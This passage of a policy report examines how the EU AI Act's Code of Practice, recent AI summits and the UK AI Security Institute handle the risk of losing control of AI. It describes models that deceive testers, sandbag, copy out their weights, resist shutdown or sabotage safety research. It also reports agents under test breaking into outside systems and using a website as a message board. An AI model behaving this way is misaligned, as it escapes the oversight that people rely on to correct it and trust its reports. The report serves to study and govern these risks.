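
1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
3. record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules;
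4. protect the model and its hardware against cyber threats.

None of the four mentions loss of control or weapons. A company that ignored loss of control would have to argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk, and Recital 110 makes that argument hard to win. Article 55 alone would still leave the company to work out how to assess the risk properly.

The third duty also has a gap. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not cover a case where a developer catches its model lying in the laboratory.

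### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the Code, with comments from companies and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET notes that providers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

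The drafters described the CBRN and cyber risks largely in terms of a model lowering barriers for "malicious actors", so both are mostly about misuse. Loss of control does not require a malicious actor. The Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible causes including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

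The word "reliably" makes this a broad definition, which even a brief escape from oversight would probably meet.

The Code also has a separate list of propensities that may be sources of risk, beginning with "misalignment with human intent". The list also includes a tendency to deceive, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to goal modification, and collusion with other AI models. The Seoul ministers had mentioned a propensity to evade oversight in a single passage, but imposed no duty to address it. Companies that follow the Code must consider such tendencies when they identify risks, and test for them where relevant. These provisions are good evidence that the drafters took misalignment seriously in its own right.

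### The test case, step by step

The developer first writes a framework for managing systemic risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the risks of the particular model. These must include loss of control, so the developer has to write scenarios in which people lose control of the model, even if the model is weak at biology and hacking.

The developer then analyses the risks by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate". Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched for them and found none or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

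The model is known to deceive its overseers, so its poor scores in biology and cyberattack are suspect. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it, and companies must use methods that minimise this risk. The evaluators would therefore have to check whether the model was hiding what it could do.

If the developer thinks the deception is an artefact of the tests, it can say so, but it must show its evidence. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results give some indication of behaviour outside the test. The developer's report to the AI Office must include all relevant results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially shaped the developer's view. Under Biden's executive order, the developer might have left the deception out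 of its report.

The Code is weakest on misalignment at the next step, when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Including propensities is optional. Suppose a developer's only unacceptable tier for loss of control is a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server and survive there. A model that deceives its overseers but can't do this stays below the tier, so the developer may release it. A company that had chosen the ability to evade oversight as its tier would probably have to hold the same model back.

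The argument for relying on capabilities is that a model that behaves well only when watched could pass a test of its propensities, while good testers have a fair chance of finding out what it can do. But this approach allows a company to fully document a model's dishonesty and still release it.

The developer has less freedom than under the Seoul commitments. It must have a risk tier for loss of control and leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or the model subverts its safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue the model's development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

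Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's outputs, limiting access to vetted users and making the model's reasoning easier to read. The company must also describe the safeguards' limits. The rules' example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and call for isolated test environments so that it can't copy itself out of them.

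The developer completes its report on a model before the model's release, and the AI Office normally receives the report by the release date. The developer does not have to wait for approval.

After that, the developer has to monitor the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The drafters explicitly counted a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach. None of these deadlines applies to the deception in the test case.

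### Who signed, and what signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral are among the signatories named in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55. Companies that do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they meet their duties by other adequate means. Companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A future European technical standard would give companies more protection, because the law would presume that those who met it complied.

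In practice, the Code has become the standard for all providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A company that left loss of control out of its assessment would therefore have to justify the omission, whether or not it had signed.

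### Are the duties too vague or too costly?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe.

He had a point about uncertainty. The drafters asked for "appropriate" measures throughout, which they defined as "suitable and necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but they did not say how large a risk of losing control is acceptable. They could reply that methods for testing AI change quickly, and that a fixed test for deception written in 2025 could have been useless a year later. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They also gave firm numbers where they could, such as the reporting deadlines and the 20 working days they considered enough for most evaluations.

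The vagueness should trouble safety advocates at least as much as companies when the risk is loss of control. A developer can satisfy the text with an undemanding tier, and nobody will know how undemanding a tier can be until the Commission rejects one as too weak.

The drafters themselves raised a similar complaint about costs. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In December 2024 such models came from "a handful of companies", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But the threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Many of those would be far behind the frontier, and some would come from smaller European companies. The drafters urged the Commission to raise the threshold or create a quick way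 to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text as of 27 July 2026.

American and Chinese companies have the same duties when they sell in the EU, so the rules give them no advantage over European rivals there. Smaller companies may file less detailed reports, and a model no riskier than one already assessed needs less testing. These rules do not remove the worry that developers will release their best models in Europe late or not at all. That worry is harder to assess because companies can delay a launch for many reasons and don't have to say which one was decisive.

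### The turn to competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus

By 2025 the Commission shared some of the critics' concerns. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report it commissioned that regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced large investments in AI and said it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, saying that consultations that year had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice.

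The Omnibus became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. Most were due to apply from August 2026 and will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus did not change the main systemic-risk provisions. The Commission's online edition of the Act shows no Omnibus amendment to Article 51. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

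The Omnibus delayed the rules on biased hiring tools but not those on loss of control. The Commission linked the delay to technical standards that companies needed for high-risk systems and did not yet have, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had the Code. Postponing the systemic-risk duties would also have meant suspending rules that had applied since August 2025. So although the outcome seems to support the critics of the Bletchley summit, it does not show that European lawmakers ranked loss of control higher.

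The Omnibus also addressed a present harm. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the systemic-risk rules.

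### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can demand information. It can test a model or have others test it. It can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after a dialogue in which the company may offer binding commitments. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The developer in the test case earns more than $1 billion a year, so its maximum fine would exceed $30 million.

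The Commission's power to order a withdrawal matters more for the test case, and neither UK AISI nor the officials who received reports under Biden's order had it. The Commission could demand access to a model, run its own tests and, if the results were bad enough, take the model off the European market before anyone was hurt.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, including tests by outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The rest concerned copyright and transparency. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), a spokesman said that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq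 connects that figure to the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If that is right, much of the AI Office's first use of its powers had little to do with misuse or loss of control.

It is also not entirely clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq describes them as formal and legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. The question mattered little in this round because all the companies asked about safety replied, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

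The Commission's language hardened after agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models "under control", and mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases. OpenAI had by then filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian website as a message board. The law requires companies to report without undue delay, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

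In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was examining Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen, and the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The agency's work suggests that Europe is developing its capacity to test for cyberattack risks first, though it could also test the same models for deception.

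On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred in Europe, what kind they were, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The questions covered model behaviour as well as security, but Virkkunen did not mention asking for the complete transcripts or the access to reproduce the behaviour that METR had recommended requesting. She said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she described formal investigations as a possible next step.

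Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups pressed EU leaders that month to back full enforcement. But lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One likely difficulty is that Article 3 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some models that cause trouble in tests have not been released. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. It could also point to its own guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can extend to a model used internally when that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others.

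Neither side would need these arguments if the developer in the test case sold its model in Europe. But if the developer used the model only for research inside its laboratory, it could argue that the Act did not apply, even though a model can escape its developer's control before it is sold.

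## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 to 2026

The summits after Seoul were held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Neither final declaration mentions loss of control, but the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley continued to cover it at length in new editions published shortly before each summit.

### Paris changes the subject

France named its event the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI.

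About 60 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Paris summit's final statement. Its main themes were wider access to AI, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The signatories agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The countries that signed the Paris statement said little about frontier risk. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, but the only specific danger they committed to keep addressing was the threat to information integrity. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is a slight overstatement. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources,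 describes the text as building on the two earlier summits, though praising those summits did not commit the signatories to continuing their work.

The Seoul ministers had planned to bring proposals on risk thresholds to the French summit, but the Paris statement contains none. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks by the summit did publish them, though none presented its framework there, and several used the event to show new products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

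### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and should create jobs for American workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.

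The most concrete promises were about competition. Vance said that the United States would build the most powerful AI systems with American chips and stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threatened its people. He treated misuse mainly as something hostile governments do, through censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

He did not discuss AI systems that act against their operators. Near the end he recalled holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but leaves out misalignment, because a sabre has no aims of its own.

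Vance also argued that large established companies are often the ones demanding safety rules, so politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. The warning is fair, because a company with a big legal department can absorb costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. It has less force against rules on loss of control, which so far apply mostly to developers with very large training runs rather than to the start-ups and graduate students he wanted to protect. A company can also have selfish reasons for warning about a real danger. Vance added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

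### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States declined to say why it refused to sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns frontier risk, so the refusal is poor evidence of how seriously the administration took the risk of losing control of AI, and Vance's speech is a better source.

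A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said Britain did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and still intended to legislate on AI.

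RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's refusal could show it is willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. PYMNTS reported that a British government source said the Paris approach differed from the one in 2023, which gives that reading some support. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was less convinced and found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with.

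Even if RUSI is right, Britain did not single out misalignment in its explanation. "National security" usually refers to hostile states, terrorists and hackers, and the government did not mention control in its published reasons. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also described its concern as being about "opportunity and security". Days later, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its testing institute.

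### New Delhi: adoption and access

India called its event the AI Impact Summit. The declaration, published in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Most of the shift from safety towards the spread and use of AI had already happened at the Paris summit, though Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) associates it with New Delhi, and The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) similarly contrasts India's approach with the focus on frontier risks at all three earlier summits.

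The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "misuse" or "control". In the closest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers note that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. On the five-step scale from the first section, loss of control has fallen from a mention without detail to no consideration.

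The declaration drops misuse as well as misalignment. The host's priorities explain this better than a shift in governments' concern from runaway systems to criminals, since such a shift should have left misuse in the text. For a country with few data centres and little say over the leading models, access to AI is a more immediate problem than the behaviour of a model in an American laboratory.

The embassy's list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts run as high as 91, the figure in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The list includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia, which had not signed at Bletchley. The New Delhi text contains even less about national security than the Paris declaration, so Britain's endorsement weakens the idea that it had refused to sign in Paris on principle. Brookings infers from the American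 endorsement that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance.

American officials also used the summit to promote exports of chips, cloud services and models, which they presented as a way for partner countries to build "sovereign" AI. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). So states were competing over AI in New Delhi, although the declaration did not mention it.

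In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised that they would help governments understand how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and that they would evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the Indian developer Sarvam took part alongside leading frontier companies. The second promise could help against misuse, because safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. Neither promise requires companies to stop development if a risk becomes intolerable, as the Seoul promise did. The developer in the test case could keep both by sharing usage statistics and testing its model in Hindi, without addressing the model's deception.

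Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

| Text | Control | Misuse | Competition or growth | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | "Intentional misuse" | Regulation that supports innovation | Shared research on risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Evasion of human oversight, with examples | Chemical and biological weapons | Innovation and inclusivity | Proposals on risk thresholds |
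| Paris statement, 2025 | None | Risks to the integrity of information | Access, jobs and innovation | Public-interest platform, job observatories |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | None | Wide adoption and economic growth | Voluntary platforms and guides |

Like the Bletchley Declaration, the three later texts do not make leading rival states an aim.

### The scientific reports

The leaders at Bletchley had also asked for a shared evidence base on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired all the resulting reports, and each covers loss of control.

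The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by Bengio's group, listed society losing control of general-purpose AI among the risks that could emerge, and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely this was. It attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities would grow, what steps society would take and how well those steps would work.

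The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, days before the Paris summit. It lists humanity losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes, alongside large-scale unemployment and AI-aided terrorism. According to a passage reproduced in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, experts broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. They disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its potential severity justified attention.

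The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, published in February 2026, narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It has about eight pages on loss of control, which the diplomats left out altogether that month, and about seven each on the main forms of misuse, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks.

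The experts still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, but they also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release, which makes the experts' judgment less secure. Uuk and colleagues likewise attribute the weak evidence to immature evaluation science.

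The report's standing with governments is mixed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. The published list includes China and India but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. It describes an "evidence dilemma" that a minister could cite to justify either delay or action, since acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

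Two ministers wrote forewords to the report. Kanishka Narayan, for Britain, emphasised security, opportunity and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, for India, highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take a specific safety measure if its model reaches a certain capability. Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi company commitments that month, but they contain neither thresholds nor if-then commitments. He evidently knew the scientific case, so ignorance does not explain the gap between the report and the summit.

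### The institutes' network and the United Nations

In July 2026, Singapore's state AI safety institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an updated research agenda in which scientists again gave the assessment of loss of control its own section. They proposed tracking warning signs such as a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or improve the software around it. They cautioned that tests for these abilities provide evidence about each one separately, not about whether a system could escape control altogether.

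The international network of AI safety institutes, which had first met in San Francisco, changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name refers to the network's methods and no longer mentions safety. Members can still measure whether a model deceives its overseers, but the name is no longer a reason to choose that over testing how well the model handles Hindi.

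The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the opportunities and effects of non-military AI as well as its risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, first met in Geneva in July 2026. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments, including the UN panel.

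### Abandoned or handed over?

The summits may have dropped loss of control, but there is a good case that they left it to people better able to study it. A meeting of presidents is poorly suited to discussing methods for detecting deception, and a declaration that 87 countries can endorse will never be precise. In Paris, some of the around 100 side events focused on loss of control. RUSI points to the progress in risk research presented there and to the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice.

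Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration gives a technical body any task on loss of control, so the summits did not hand the subject over to one. The scientific report predates both summits and draws its mandate from Bletchley. The UN panel is not an obvious successor either, because the report narrowed its scope partly to complement the panel, keeping frontier risks and leaving the panel broader questions such as human rights and fairness. Nobody at the later summits took up the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds, which only governments could have finished.

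The leaders abandoned the subject, but the scientific work continued because earlier leaders had set it up to run without them. If Bengio's experts concluded next year that a model could evade human control, however, the last two declarations would not oblige any government to discuss it. A response would have to come from a national institute, a regulator or a law.

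## The UK institute's change of name in February 2025 and its work since

On 14 February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute's later research shows that it gave up work on bias but kept studying loss of control, although some commentators had concluded that Britain was abandoning AI safety, the subject it had raised at Bletchley. Britain still has no law on frontier models or on the danger of losing control of them.

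### What Kyle announced

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave examples of the risks the institute would study, all of them forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, would study AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one of its first subjects. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and helping the economy grow.

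In a speech in Munich on the day of the press release, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" (Kyle, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The press release does not mention loss of control.

Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee of the House of Commons. In the letter, Kyle (2025) repeated a passage from his Munich speech almost word for word, citing the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He left out the speech's next sentence, which was about catastrophe, and the letter never uses the phrase "loss of control". A reader who knew the subject would recognise that the passage refers to misalignment,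 but on the five-step scale from the first section it is a mention without detail.

The speech and the press release came out on the same day, so the difference between them can't reflect a change of mind. Officials probably thought that crime and weapons would mean more to the public. Kyle told the committee that the new name matched what people expected of such an institute.

### The critics and Kyle's reply

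Most of the criticism concerned bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had also questioned Britain's reasons for not signing the Paris summit declaration, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Kyle partly answered this criticism in his letter, where he wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

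Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, was more worried about the defence partnership. She warned that officials might carry out superficial checks "under the banner of security" and clear models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

A third criticism, the most relevant to loss of control, came from Meyer (2025) in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*. He wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the possibility of AI "running amok", and he thought Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration. His reading was reasonable if he relied on the press release.

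Kyle had answered such criticism in advance. He said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and in a ministerial statement on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That description misstates the institute's mandate. Its founding document listed bias among the effects on society that the institute would evaluate, and Rishi Sunak had said it would cover social harms such as bias as well as the most extreme risks.

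Kyle's claim more accurately describes what the scientists had been doing. None of the 25 posts that the institute lists from before the change of name mentions bias in its title or summary, although Meyer notes that the institute had invited grant applications on the subject. But Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" that year. Kyle and Beaumont could both be right if the shift mainly meant dropping bias and adding work on crime.

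### The research agenda of May 2025

In March 2025, less than a month after the change of name, UK AISI published *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a plan for technical work on both misuse and loss of control. It set out the details in May in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which names six areas of risk:

1. Cyber misuse.
2. Dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that people could also misuse.
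3. Criminal misuse.
4. Autonomous systems.
5. Societal resilience, which includes effects on jobs and over-reliance on AI.
6. Human influence, which includes manipulation and emotional dependence.

The first three areas are about misuse, and the fourth is mostly about loss of control. The last two show that Meyer was also too quick to write that the institute had stopped watching societal risks. It remained interested in manipulation and added a new programme on society, but bias is not one of the six areas.

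Misuse gets three times as much attention as loss of control in this list, but the agenda also describes three teams that look for solutions. One works on safeguards, mainly against misuse. The other two work on control and alignment, because an AI system might act against the people who run it.

The autonomous systems team studies whether models could get round the measures meant to contain them, and whether they tend to try. Its plans include tests for self-preservation, for subverting controls and for attempts to cause catastrophic harm directly. These tests concern what models tend to do, which the 2023 founding document mentioned only in passing, so the institute's plans in this area became more ambitious after it changed its name.

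The team was particularly worried about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model could behave badly so rarely that a few tests would miss it, wait until a date when testing was probably over, or recognise that it was being tested. Officials who care only about misuse also have a reason to study sandbagging, because a model that hides its skill in biology will look safer than it is.

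The control team assumes that training may fail to give a model the aims its developer wanted. It studies how to limit the damage, for example by having other AI models monitor the system and by restricting what it can access. The team focuses on AI that companies use inside their own laboratories, where it may have access to sensitive code and equipment. It studies whether safeguards there would stop a model from stealing its own weights or company secrets, running copies of itself without permission, or sabotaging safety research. The EU's AI Act may not apply to such a model if its developer uses it only for research.

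The alignment team works on systems so capable that monitoring would no longer be reliable. In a post published the day after the agenda, the AI Security Institute's researchers wrote that no known technical measure is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They worked on honesty first, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults.

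They look for what they call asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if training has converged (roughly, settled on a stable result), then some claim about the model must be true, such as that it answers honestly. These proofs are useful only if there are also good reasons to think that real training converges, and training may not converge if the model never tries some of the behaviours open to it.

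One method the team hopes to use is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person who could not answer it alone can judge which is right. The known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so complicated that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to refute it. The team was looking for extra conditions that would rule out such arguments.

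This is basic research with little bearing on fraud or making weapons, so a government that no longer worried about misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to pay for it.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays for alignment research elsewhere. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The first backers named in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and averaged about £450,000.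 The fund offers researchers up to £1 million.

British ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit was ending. The government was paying for research on a danger left out of the summit declaration it had endorsed, which supports the view that such declarations understate what some governments worry about. But ministers avoided alarming language at home too, and said the research would help ensure that AI systems "work as they're supposed to".

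The fund is good evidence of concern about misalignment but weaker evidence of the size of Britain's own commitment, because OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total and other companies and philanthropists also contributed.

Khlaaf's warning about industry partnerships also applies here, because developers are helping to fund research on the failings of their own products. The danger is smaller than if they paid for tests of a particular model, because most grantees study general problems and do not decide whether a product is fit for release. But a fund that depends on companies could still avoid questions those companies find awkward.

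### What the institute has published

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute summed up two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 models. The report's section on loss of control covers self-replication and sandbagging, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Models were getting better at some of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, but only in simplified test settings. The AI Security Institute's researchers found that the best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep it running. Some models could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when testers told them to. According to CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, the researchers had no evidence of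 a model attempting to copy itself or sandbag without being asked.

The findings on misuse were more immediate. The length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months, and AI was making some risky laboratory work accessible to novices, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Safeguards were improving. For some types of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. But the AI Security Institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined.

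The AI Security Institute's list of publications has 72 posts dated between the change of name and 26 October 2026. The table gives a rough count of them by subject, based on their titles and summaries. A post counts as misuse if it is mainly about the harm people could do with a model, or ways of stopping them. It counts as loss of control if it is mainly about what a model does or might do against the wishes of the people running it, or ways of preventing that. Posts that cover both equally, and those on other subjects, count as "other". Tests of cyber ability count as misuse because the institute's agenda treats them that way.

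| Subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 19 | Cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5; fraud; child sexual abuse material; safeguards for biological models |
| Loss of control | 18 | Self-replication; sandbagging; misalignment in Claude models; sabotage of safety research; monitoring of AI agents |
| Other | 35 | Persuasion; effects on work; testing tools and statistics; partnerships |

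Several posts could go in a different row, so the exact counts are less informative than the fact that the first two rows are nearly equal. Seven of the posts under misuse report tests of cyber abilities that would also help a misaligned model escape its developer. Secrecy, however, probably makes the misuse count too low, because it hides more of the work on misuse. The research agenda leaves out the details of the dual-use science programme and says that the full scope of methods and objectives could not be published because the work is sensitive.

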